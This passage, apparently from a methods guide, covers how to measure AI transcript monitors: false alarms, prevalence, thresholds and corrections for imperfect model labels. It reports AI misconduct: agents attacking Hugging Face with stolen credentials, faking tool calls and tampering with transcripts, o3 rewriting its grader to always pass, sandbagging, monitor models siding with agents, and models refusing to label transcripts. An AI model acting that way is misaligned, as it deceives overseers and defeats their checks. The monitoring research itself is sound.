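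Neither estimate covers kinds of failure that the reviewers wouldn't recognise, such as the slightly wrong energy values that a database returned in Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry task. The reviewers would never count such a kind among those seen once, and they wouldn't find it by reading another 7,500 transcripts in the same way. Checking the values against a second database could reveal it, and both estimates would then have to be recalculated to include it.

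## Measuring false positives

Adding a second detector or lowering a threshold catches more failures, but it also raises more false alarms. The archive's owner can count these in three ways, and each helps with a different decision. Suppose the archive's 10,000 transcripts cover 30 days:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Helps the owner decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 150 false alarms / 9,800 failure-free transcripts | 1.5% | which detector to use |
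| Share of flags that are false | 150 false alarms / 300 flags | 50% | what to do when a flag comes in |
| False alarms per day | 150 false alarms / 30 days | 5 | how many reviewers to employ |

If traffic grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the detector will raise 50 false alarms per day, but the two percentages will stay the same. If the agent improves and fails half as often, the share of false flags rises from 50% to about 67%, because the detector catches fewer failures but wrongly flags just as many clean transcripts. An owner who looked only at that share would think the detector had got worse.

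The share of false flags also determines how much a company can automate. If half the flags are wrong, it would be reckless to cancel refunds automatically, but reasonable to have a person check each flag.

### Reviewing a random sample of flags

The staff read all 300 flags in the archive. Suppose a later archive of 100,000 transcripts produces 3,000 flags, too many to read in full, so the staff read 200 chosen at random. If 100 of those are false, the estimated share of false flags is 50%, with an exact 95% interval of 43% to 57%. Across all 3,000 flags, that is between 1,290 and 1,710 false alarms. With roughly 98,000 failure-free transcripts, the false-positive rate is between 1.3% and 1.7%.

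This is an efficient way to measure a low false-positive rate. People would have to read about 12,000 clean transcripts to get an equally narrow interval.

The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the highest scores will see a smaller share of false alarms than the full set contains. They also need to choose between sampling flags and sampling transcripts. If they sample flags, a transcript with ten flags is ten times as likely to appear as one with a single flag. A transcript with a real failure, such as a wrong refund, may also carry a false flag for rudeness. That flag wastes a reviewer's time and lowers precision if the owner counts individual flags, but it doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which covers only transcripts without failures.

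Some flags are correct but not worth attention. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli describes how his GitHub team uses AI agents to look for security flaws in other people's software. For every finding, a researcher checks whether the bug is real and whether it deserves a report. Reviewers of transcripts should record these two answers separately. If they dismiss a real but trivial failure as a false alarm, the detector will look less accurate than it is under the owner's definition of failure.

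Stöckli also says that 95% of the team's reports lead to a fix. This figure covers only the findings left after the researchers threw out the bad ones, so the agents' own precision could be much lower. Anyone who quotes a detector's precision should say whether people filtered the flags first.

### Running the detector on clean transcripts

Each new prompt or threshold changes which transcripts the detector flags, and somebody has to read the flagged ones. Once people have confirmed that a set of transcripts contains no failures, engineers can count each new version's false positives on that set without further reading.

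A transcript is confirmed clean if two people read it in full, without seeing any flags, and neither finds a failure. The random sample of 1,000 transcripts that the staff read for the failure inventory already contains about 980 such transcripts. The detector would flag about 15 of them, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5%, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The owner should keep transcripts marked "cannot tell" out of the clean set and report how many there were and how many the detector flagged.

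If the detector flags none of the clean transcripts, the rule of three applies, as it did for the unflagged sample. Zero flags on 3,000 clean transcripts show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Zero flags on 100 show only that it is below 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million clean transcripts, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 clean transcripts with no flags. These bounds hold only if the transcripts are independent, so 3,000 runs of the same ten tasks would give a much weaker bound.

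A transcript can contain a failure even if nobody has reported one. METR, for example, expects about 6% of the unreviewed "benign" runs in MALT to be mislabelled. A perfect detector of all the labelled behaviours would flag those runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%, which is more than METR's staff could handle. METR therefore calculated its results only on benign runs that people had checked.

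Even careful readers miss some failures. If the two readers miss 4 of the 20 failures in the sample, they will put 984 transcripts in the clean set. The detector might flag 3 of those 4 as well as the 15 actual false alarms, for a measured rate of 1.8% instead of 1.5%, which hardly matters. But if a much better detector flagged the same 3 and raised only one false alarm, its measured rate would be 0.4%, four times the true rate. The better the detector, the more carefully people have to check the clean set, and they should reread any transcript in it that the detector flags.

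### Why easy clean transcripts flatter the detector

Suppose that 9,300 of the archive's failure-free transcripts are routine and 500 are awkward. In an awkward transcript, the agent may recover from a tool error, or refund $90 with a manager's approval that appears 40 messages earlier. The detector flags 50 of the routine transcripts and 100 of the awkward ones:

| Clean transcripts in the test | Flagged | False-positive rate |
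|---|---|---|
| Routine only | 50 of 9,300 | 0.5% |
| Awkward only | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| All, as in the archive | 150 of 9,800 | 1.5% |

An owner who tests only on routine transcripts will expect 50 false alarms and get 150. It is easy to do this by accident, for instance by building the clean set from short runs, runs that passed every automatic check, or simulated conversations in which nothing unusual happens.

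In its main results on reward hacking, METR compared the reward-hacking runs only with entirely benign ones and left out runs with other labels, such as giving up early. This is sensible for METR's purpose, since METR says it cares more about separating misbehaviour from benign runs than about telling kinds of misbehaviour apart. But an owner who wants a detector for reward hacking alone will also have agents that give up early, and each flag on one of those runs is a false alarm that the main results don't count. METR gives some results for this harder version of the test in an appendix.

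Another hard case, from Stöckli's work, is a function that runs arbitrary commands. It looks dangerous, but it may be the software's purpose, and it is a flaw only if the software's developers didn't intend it. GitHub's agents therefore record what the software is meant to do before they look at the code. A detector that reads transcripts may similarly need the company's refund policy to recognise a permitted refund.

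The clean set should be a random sample, so that awkward transcripts appear in it as often as they do in the archive. A separate set of awkward transcripts can show what confuses the detector, but the share of them it wrongly flags should not be reported as its overall false-positive rate.

### False alarms that are missing from the inventory

Many evaluations compare a detector's flags with an existing list of failures and count every unmatched flag as a false positive. If the list is incomplete, some of these flags will be real failures that the readers missed.

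Suppose the owner has an inventory for the whole archive, but it lists only 160 of the 200 failures. Of the detector's 300 flags, 120 match a listed failure and 180 don't. Measured precision is therefore 120/300, or 40%. But 30 of the unmatched flags are real failures, so true precision is 150/300, or 50%. The measured false-positive rate is also too high, at 180/9,840, or 1.8%, instead of 1.5%. Measured recall is correct in this example, because 120/160 and 150/200 are both 75%.

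The error is largest for the most accurate detectors. A detector that flagged exactly the 200 real failures would have a measured precision of 80%, because the 40 failures that people had overlooked would be counted as false alarms.

The remedy is to review the unmatched flags blind. The staff mix the 180 transcripts with others, some with matched flags and some with none, and remove every sign of the detector's verdict. New readers then review them all. If there isn't time to read every transcript in full, the staff can turn each flag into a neutral question, such as "Did a manager approve the refund at step 6?", and write similar questions for the transcripts without flags. Readers who instead see the detector's explanation ("the agent bypassed the approval policy") may accept it without checking. If they accepted one in ten of the 150 false flags, they would confirm 45 unmatched flags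 instead of 30, and the measured precision would be 55%.

Reviewing only the unmatched flags biases both recall and precision. As with the smaller inventory, adding only failures that the detector caught inflates recall, here from 75% to 150/190, or 79%. Precision can only go up, because nobody rechecks the matched flags. If 6 of the 120 matched flags rested on mistakes in the inventory, true precision would be 48%, and this review would never reveal it. The owner should therefore have a random sample of matched flags and of unflagged transcripts reread in the same way, and calculate recall from the original blind inventory.

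### How prevalence changes the load

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain a failure. It catches 900 failures and raises 49,950 false alarms (5% of 999,000), so fewer than 2 in 100 flags are correct. At half an hour per flag, reviewing them all would take about 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 13 people.

Precision depends on prevalence in the following way:

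precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The same detector therefore looks very different on other collections of a million transcripts:

| Prevalence | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Test sets tend to resemble the lower rows because their makers want plenty of failures. METR's reward-hacking test had roughly 100 reward-hacking runs and 1,014 benign ones. A detector with 87% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 63% on that mix, but less than 2% if one transcript in 1,000 contained a failure. Precision measured on a test set therefore does not apply to an archive with a different prevalence.

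Prevalence also depends on which AI system the detector monitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tested how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a detector's flags would be right 13% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97% of the time for Gemini. The scenarios were designed for testing, so both the rates and the precision are probably lower in ordinary use.

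If one transcript in 1,000 contains a failure, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Improving recall hardly increases the share of correct flags. In a million transcripts, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 49,950 false alarms, and raising its recall from 90% to 100% would catch only 100 more failures.

### Choosing a threshold from review capacity

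If the detector gives each transcript a score, the owner can set the threshold based on how many flags the reviewers have time to read. In the archive, the staff can read 10 flags per day, or 300 in 30 days, so the owner sorts 30 days of recent transcripts by score and puts the threshold just below the 300th-highest score. The owner then measures recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold on labelled transcripts that weren't used to choose it.

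It also helps to look at the neighbouring options:

| Threshold | Flags | Real failures | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 110 | 50 | 55% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Current | 300 | 150 | 150 | 75% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Low | 1,300 | 190 | 1,110 | 95% | 11.3% | 650 |

Lowering the threshold from high to current finds 40 more failures and takes 70 more hours, or 1.75 hours per failure. Lowering it again, from current to low, finds another 40 but takes 12.5 hours per failure. That much time is worth spending to find a deleted database but not a $50 refund error, so the owner may want separate thresholds for different kinds of failure.

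METR worked backwards in this way when it estimated that its staff could handle a 5% false-positive rate during an evaluation, which is at most a couple of hundred false alarms in a few thousand runs. The same rate would be unmanageable for a company with a million transcripts. METR thinks detectors still have significant room for improvement when very few false positives are acceptable.

A failure that the detector flags is still missed if nobody reviews the flag. In the example with a million transcripts, reviewers who have time for 5,000 of the 50,850 flags will see about 88 of the 900 flagged failures if they pick at random. The whole process therefore has a recall of about 9%, even though the detector's recall is 90%. A higher threshold would almost certainly raise that figure, since reviewers would spend their time on the most suspicious transcripts.

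But language models often give scores that are hard to set a threshold on. METR found that its detectors mostly gave scores of 0 or 10, although GPT-5 gave more scores in between than the others. If nearly all flagged transcripts have a score of 10, raising the threshold from 2 to 9 removes almost none of them. Averaging scores from several runs or several models, as CAISI does, should produce more values in between. If 600 transcripts are still tied at 10 and the staff can read only 300, they should choose those at random and count the rest as not reviewed.

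### A second model that rejects flags

Another way to reduce false alarms is to give each flag to a second model, instruct it to look for an innocent explanation, and drop the flag if it finds one. Since the second model sees only flagged transcripts, it can remove false alarms and real catches but never add a catch. Both rates therefore fall:

new recall = recall × share of correct flags that the second model keeps

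new false-positive rate = false-positive rate × share of false flags that it keeps

Suppose the second model keeps 120 of the archive's 150 correct flags and 30 of the 150 false ones. Recall falls from 75% to 60%, the false-positive rate falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, and precision rises from 50% to 80%. The owner should compare this with raising the threshold, which requires no second model. At the high threshold in the table above, recall is 55% with 50 false alarms, so the second model is better on both. If it had kept only 100 correct flags and 60 false ones, it would have been worse on both.

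With a million transcripts and 1,000 failures, even a second model as good as this one would leave 720 correctly flagged failures and 9,990 false positives, a precision of only 7%.

The owner has to measure what the second model discards. In the archive, it rejects 150 flags, of which 30 are real failures. If the staff read a random 50 of the rejected flags, they will find about 10 real failures. Without this check, the owner would see precision rise to 80% and might not notice that the second model had rejected a fifth of the real failures that had been flagged.

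A sceptical reviewer can make serious mistakes. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and relied heavily on language models to read the agents' transcripts. According to Semafor, one AI analyst raised a concern, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated it, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack. If the second analyst had been able to veto concerns, the investigators might never have seen this one.

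This doesn't seem to have been an isolated mistake. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects the warnings that METR published with its findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol would often adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript without questioning it. A second model that does this will tend to reject correct flags when the agent has justified its misconduct well. It seems safer to use the second model's objections to decide which flags people read first, and to let it reject flags on its own only for minor failures.

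People also reject correct flags. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives and left flawed environments in training. Such mistakes also make the detector look worse than it is, because each wrongly dismissed flag counts as a false alarm. Reviewers can easily make these mistakes when false alarms are common. A reviewer who dismissed all 50,850 flags in the earlier example without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

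### Hall and Thompson's test of newer models

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests on the MALT transcripts. They used two models that METR had already tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so the results would be comparable. They also added a second collection of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

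Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they wanted to keep METR's. Evaluators have to state how they treat refusals. If a refusal counts as "not flagged", a model that always refuses has a false-positive rate of zero and a recall of zero.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR's best results a year earlier were 87% and 78%. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function to always give a pass. The models missed some less obvious cases.

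Better models may not explain the improvement on reward hacking. GPT-5 was METR's best detector in 2025, and OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives GPT-5 a recall of 98%. If that figure is right, the same model did much better with roughly the same prompt. One possible reason is that the two tests probably used different sets of transcripts, since METR published only 7,179 of its 10,919.

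Detection of sandbagging hardly improved, and there may be a limit to how much it can. METR's detectors did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, and METR thinks that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. The 80% figure is also weak evidence about natural sandbagging, because METR provoked most of the cases in MALT.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. This figure is second-hand, and like any precision, it applies only to one mix of transcripts. With a 5% false-positive rate and a recall between 80% and 98%, a precision of 40% would mean that 3% to 4% of transcripts contained a failure. If only one transcript in 1,000 did, the same detectors would raise more than 50 false alarms per catch.

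Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem feasible for catching nearly every case of bad behaviour, because false alarms multiply as one tries to catch more. But they consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, which doesn't require finding every case.

The example with a million transcripts supports the second half of this conclusion, as long as people check some of the flags. The detector flags 5.1% of the transcripts, while the true prevalence is 0.1%, so the raw share of flags is useless as an estimate of prevalence. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't work either, because if the owner measured the 5% false-positive rate on about 1,000 clean transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 6.5%, a difference of tens of thousands of transcripts.

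Suppose instead that the staff read 1,000 of the flags, chosen at random. They will find about 18 real failures, so the detector caught between about 540 and 1,440 in all. If its recall is known to be 90%, the prevalence is between 0.06% and 0.16%. Reading 1,000 random transcripts without a detector would turn up one failure on average, which gives an interval from almost zero to 0.56%. The detector therefore makes the estimate several times more precise for the same amount of reading, but the owner still needs to know its recall.

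Whether catching nearly every failure is feasible depends more on the size of the archive than Hall and Thompson's wording suggests. In the archive of 10,000 transcripts, the low threshold catches 95% of the failures with 650 hours of review, while one person would need 5,000 hours to read everything. An owner worried about deleted databases might well pay for that review, but almost nobody could pay for the same approach with a million transcripts a month.

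## Using model labels in place of human ones, and correcting for their errors

Two people reading 1,000 transcripts need about 1,000 hours between them. A stronger model could label the whole archive instead, and its list could serve as the failure inventory. However, the detector's recall would then be measured against labels that may be wrong, so the result could be far above or below the true recall, even though 10,000 labels would make the confidence interval narrow.

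### What an imperfect list does to recall

Suppose the stronger model, used as the reference model, has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It finds 160 of the archive's 200 failures and wrongly lists 98 of the 9,800 failure-free transcripts, so its inventory contains 258 supposed failures. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, the detector flags 120 of the 160 real failures and one or two of the 98 false ones. The detector's measured recall is then about 47%, while its true recall is 75%.

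The general formula, for unrelated errors, is

measured recall = share of the list that is real × recall + share that is false × false-positive rate

which here is 62% × 75% + 38% × 1.5%. The reference model is better than the detector on both measures, but over a third of its list is wrong because failures are rare. If the archive contained 2,000 failures instead of 200, the measured recall would be about 71.5%, which is close to the truth. At 2% prevalence, the reference model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.12% to get within 5 percentage points.

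Two language models' errors are seldom unrelated, and shared errors push the figure up. The table shows the effect, including what happens if people read the 258 listed transcripts and remove the false ones:

| Errors of the two models | Measured recall | After people remove the false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 47% | 75% |
| Same misses | 59% | 94% |
| Same misses and same false alarms | 96% | 94% |

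In the second row, the 40 failures that the reference model misses are all among the detector's 50 misses, so the detector has flagged 150 of the 160 real failures on the list. In the third row, the 98 false entries are also among the detector's 150 false alarms. Both cases are extreme, and real models will fall somewhere in between. Removing the false entries is worth the 129 hours one reader needs to do it, but it can't restore the failures missing from the list. It can even move measured recall further from the true value, because the false entries lowered it and partly offset the effect of the shared misses.

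### Correcting for known error rates

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that estimates prevalence from an imperfect screening test:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The detector flagged 3% of the archive and has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.9847, so the formula gives (0.03 + 0.9847 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9847 − 1), or 2%, which is correct.

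The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. If the owner assumes a specificity of 0.98, the estimate falls to 1.4%. At 0.97 it falls to zero, because a false-positive rate of 3% would account for all the flags. Any lower specificity gives a negative estimate.

This use of the formula requires the detector's recall as an input. To estimate recall, the owner can apply the formula to the reference model's labels instead, once for the 300 flagged transcripts and once for the 9,700 unflagged ones. The reference model lists about 40.5% of the flagged transcripts and 1.41% of the unflagged ones:

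- flagged: (0.405 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 50%, or 150 failures
- unflagged: (0.0141 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.52%, or 50 failures

That gives a recall of 75%, but only because the reference model's error rates are exactly right. A small mistake in its false-positive rate changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumed false-positive rate of the reference model | Estimated missed failures | Estimated recall |
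|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 74 | 67% |
| 1.0% | 50 | 75% |
| 1.2% | 26 | 85% |
| 1.4% | 1 | 99% |

Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 clean transcripts, nearly the whole archive.

The formula also assumes that the reference model has the same error rates on flagged and unflagged transcripts. If the detector and the reference model miss the same failures, the reference model does very well on flagged transcripts and badly on unflagged ones, and the corrected recall is 94%. To detect this, people would have to measure the reference model's error rates on the unflagged transcripts alone, which contain few failures, rather than on a mixture of the two.

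### When calibrating a model costs more than it saves

People have to label transcripts to learn a model's error rates, and they could have used that time to count failures directly. Choi and colleagues compared the two options. For a corrected prevalence, they give the approximate variance as

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*α*(1 − *α*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *α*)²

Here *θ* is the prevalence, *s* the model's sensitivity and *α* its false-positive rate. The model flags a share *q* of *M* transcripts, and people have labelled *n*₁ failures and *n*₀ clean transcripts to measure its error rates. Labelling more transcripts with the model shrinks only the first term.

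Suppose the staff measure the detector's error rates on the earlier random sample, with its 20 failures and 980 clean transcripts. The corrected prevalence then has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Most of its variance comes from the third term, the uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Counting the 20 failures in the 1,000 transcripts, without using the detector, would have given a standard error of about 0.4 points.

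Choi and colleagues tested this by having eight models check one another's answers to exam questions, which gave 56 pairs per test. They calculated how many human labels each pair would need to estimate the answering model's accuracy as precisely as a plain random sample would. Only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer labels than the random sample on MMLU-Pro, a text test, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which uses images.

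A judge's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether using it would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the answers of a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly, and using it took about 31% fewer labels than checking Llama directly. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

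Even these results favour the judges, because the calculation leaves out the reading needed to find enough examples of the rarer class. This omission matters little for exam questions but a lot for the archive, where a reader needs 25 hours to find one failure. By the same calculation, the reference model with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would save the owner at most 9% of the labels.

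### Prediction-powered inference

The comparison treats human labels as useful only for measuring the model's errors. If people label a random sample, the same labels also show directly how common failures are. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It starts from the model's labels on everything and corrects them by the difference between human and model labels on the sample:

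prevalence = model's rate in the archive + (human rate − model's rate) in the sample

The reference model flags 2.58% of the archive as failures. In the random sample of 1,000, people find 20 failures and the model flags about 26, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2.58% + (2.0% − 2.6%), or 1.98%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct, and the owner doesn't need to know the model's error rates. A bad model does make the estimate less precise. At low prevalence, the method is more precise than counting the failures in the sample only if the model disagrees with people less often than failures occur. The reference model disagrees with the true labels on 1.4% of transcripts, compared with a prevalence of 2%, so the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.37 percentage points. The detector's own flags are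 wrong on 200 transcripts, exactly 2%, so using them this way wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

A later version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, about 0.6 here, the standard error falls to 0.32 points. The owner has to estimate that weight from the same human labels, and Choi and colleagues note that this can add substantial uncertainty when there are few labels.

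For recall, the owner needs the number of missed failures, so the method has to work on the 9,700 unflagged transcripts. Failures make up only 0.5% of these, and the reference model's 1% false-positive rate matters much more. It lists about 137 unflagged transcripts, 40 of them real failures. If the staff can read 500 unflagged transcripts, they have several ways to use that list:

| Use of the reference model's labels | Standard error of the missed-failure count |
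|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 27 |
| Read all 137 listed transcripts and a random 363 of the others | 16 |

The last option is the stratified sampling described earlier, with the reference model's list as one stratum. It is by far the best option here because people relabel everything the model marked as suspicious. It's also fairly safe, because if the reference model misses the same failures as the detector, the standard error rises to about 30, which is no worse than ignoring the model.

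### Bounds on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best explain all the labels together, but allows only plausible values for sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The method falls between prediction-powered inference, which doesn't use the owner's knowledge of the model's error rates, and Rogan and Gladen's formula, which treats those rates as exact.

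With *θ* as prevalence, *s* as sensitivity and *α* as false-positive rate, the method maximises

*n*₁₁ log(*θs*) + *n*₁₀ log(*θ*(1 − *s*)) + *n*₀₁ log((1 − *θ*)*α*) + *n*₀₀ log((1 − *θ*)(1 − *α*)) + *m*₁ log(*q*) + *m*₀ log(1 − *q*)

where *q* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*α* is the share that the model should flag. The *n*'s count transcripts with both labels, with the human label first, so *n*₁₀ is the number of failures the model missed. The numbers *m*₁ and *m*₀ count the flagged and unflagged transcripts that only the model has labelled.

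Shen and colleagues take the bounds for *s* and *α* from the human-labelled sample, using intervals with a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the reference model finds 16 of the 20 failures in the archive's sample and wrongly lists 10 of the 980 clean transcripts, the bounds are about 67% and 87% for its sensitivity, and about 0.7% and 1.5% for its false-positive rate. More human labels give tighter bounds.

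The researchers tested the method by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the judge, and how often another model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe replies, with LLaMA-3.3-70B as the judge. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the replies. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

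These gains look larger than they are because they are measured in mean squared error. A 9% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error by about 5%, and a 30% reduction lowers it by about 16%. The tests also used short texts and fairly weak judges, so they provide little evidence about long transcripts. Without bounds, the likelihood method is about as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

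Wrong bounds cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the user fixes each error rate at a single value. They found that when failures are rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate biases the prevalence estimate far more than an equal mistake in sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, the bias is 49 times as large. If the archive's owner fixed the reference model's false-positive rate at 1.5% when it was actually 1%, the estimated prevalence would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. So it seems unwise to use bounds from another archive, where clean transcripts may be easier or harder to label correctly.

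### Estimating error rates without correct labels

Latent-class models need no correct labels. They treat the true verdict as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with two tests and two groups with different prevalences.

Suppose the owner divides the archive into customer-service and coding transcripts and runs both the detector and the reference model on each group. The six unknowns are the prevalence of failures in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each model. Each group gives four counts (both models flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags), but only three are independent because the four must add up to the group's total. Two groups give six independent counts, enough to solve for the six unknowns. With three detectors, one group is enough because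 it has seven unknowns and gives seven independent counts.

The method assumes that each model has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful for such different kinds of work. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that one model is equally likely to miss a real failure whether or not the other misses it, and the same holds for false alarms on clean transcripts.

If the two models miss the same failures, the result can be badly wrong without any sign in the data. Suppose the reference model's 40 misses are all among the detector's 50. Neither model flagged those 40 transcripts, so the calculation will treat them as clean. It will give a total of about 160 failures, with recall near 100% for the reference model and near 94% for the detector, and these estimates will fit the counts almost perfectly. People could find the mistake only by reading unflagged transcripts,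 and the owner could then use one of the methods that rely on human labels.

### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

Evaluators often support model-made labels by showing that a second model gives nearly the same ones. If two reference models each have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the kappa between them is 0.49 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when their errors are identical. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, and in the second case both models mislabel the same 98 non-failures as failures.

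Agreement was high on BaitBench, the test with planted shortcuts. To check their two main judges, Prasad and colleagues had a third model, GLM-5.2, judge all 1,258 runs. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, and none of the tested agents came from its family. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4's verdicts don't depend on a quirk of that model or on bias towards its own model family.

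Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. The judges had the hidden test scores and the same definition of reward hacking, so any competent reader given both would tend to reach the same verdict, even where the definition was wrong. The two main judges agreed much less on the coin-flip task, with a kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.87 overall. In that task, agents often read the test answers and used them to compare candidate programs, which under the prompt's rules didn't count as reward hacking on its own. Someone who disagrees with that rule would reject many verdicts on which the judges agree.

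Prasad and colleagues also compared their judges' verdicts with human annotations, which can show whether the judges are accurate. They compared the verdicts with the gap in test scores too, but they call this a coherence check, not independent validation, because the judges had seen the scores.

Agreement between models can still help decide which items people should label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores follow human scores when people can label only a few items. The method draws 20 random subsets, calculates how closely the judge agrees with other models on each, and picks the subset where that agreement is nearest to its value on the full collection. People label only this subset, and the judge's agreement with their labels is the final estimate.

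Across 15 datasets, the estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the truth than those from a random subset, and people needed to label 32.5% fewer items to reach the same error. The method works only if a subset that represents how the judge agrees with other models also represents how it agrees with people. Unlike random sampling, it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, and Unell and colleagues tested it on correlations between scores, not on recall for rare failures.

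### When models do most of the reading

In some investigations, people can read only a small part of the material. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report examining about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the whole set to 10,000 typical novels.

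The three investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI supplied. They searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack or tampering with transcripts. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up the context and wrote a summary. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages themselves, mostly ones the agents had picked out.

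They don't give recall or false-positive rates for the twelve searches, but some of their checks show that the agents missed things. Early on, they had only about 285 transcripts. To test how complete this set was, an agent searched it for whoever had written each of 15 messages about the attack, and succeeded for 3. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found 6 in the same transcripts, so the agent had found at most half of those present. Six cases are too few for a precise recall figure, but the agent's misses made the set look even less complete than it was.

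The search for faked tool calls also missed some. An initial search for deception found no faked calls. A later search for tampering led to 96 transcripts with faked calls, about 7% of the set, but the investigators know of several cases it missed, including one by the agent that started the attackers' message board. They therefore present 96 as a minimum.

Missed cases matter less when the behaviour is common. One of the searches found that about 700 of the 1,300 agents took part in the attack. If that search had 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate (invented figures), Rogan and Gladen's formula would raise the number to about 750, which hardly changes the finding. Missed cases matter more in the search for agents that tried to warn a human. It found between three and six cases, and in all of them the agent considered a warning but didn't send one, so a single missed warning would change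 the conclusion that no agent gave one.

Some results also depended on how the behavior was defined. A narrow search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate, using looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, was about 50%.

Wijk and colleagues caution that the agents may have made errors that nobody caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

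The investigators are also concerned that the agents' biases shaped their own impressions, particularly GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to side with the agent it was reading about. In the case where a second analyst cited the board's approval, the attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and even the first analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators suspect that their anecdotes may make the attackers look better intentioned, or better coordinated, than they were. Adding more transcripts, or more analysts with the same bias, would not correct this.

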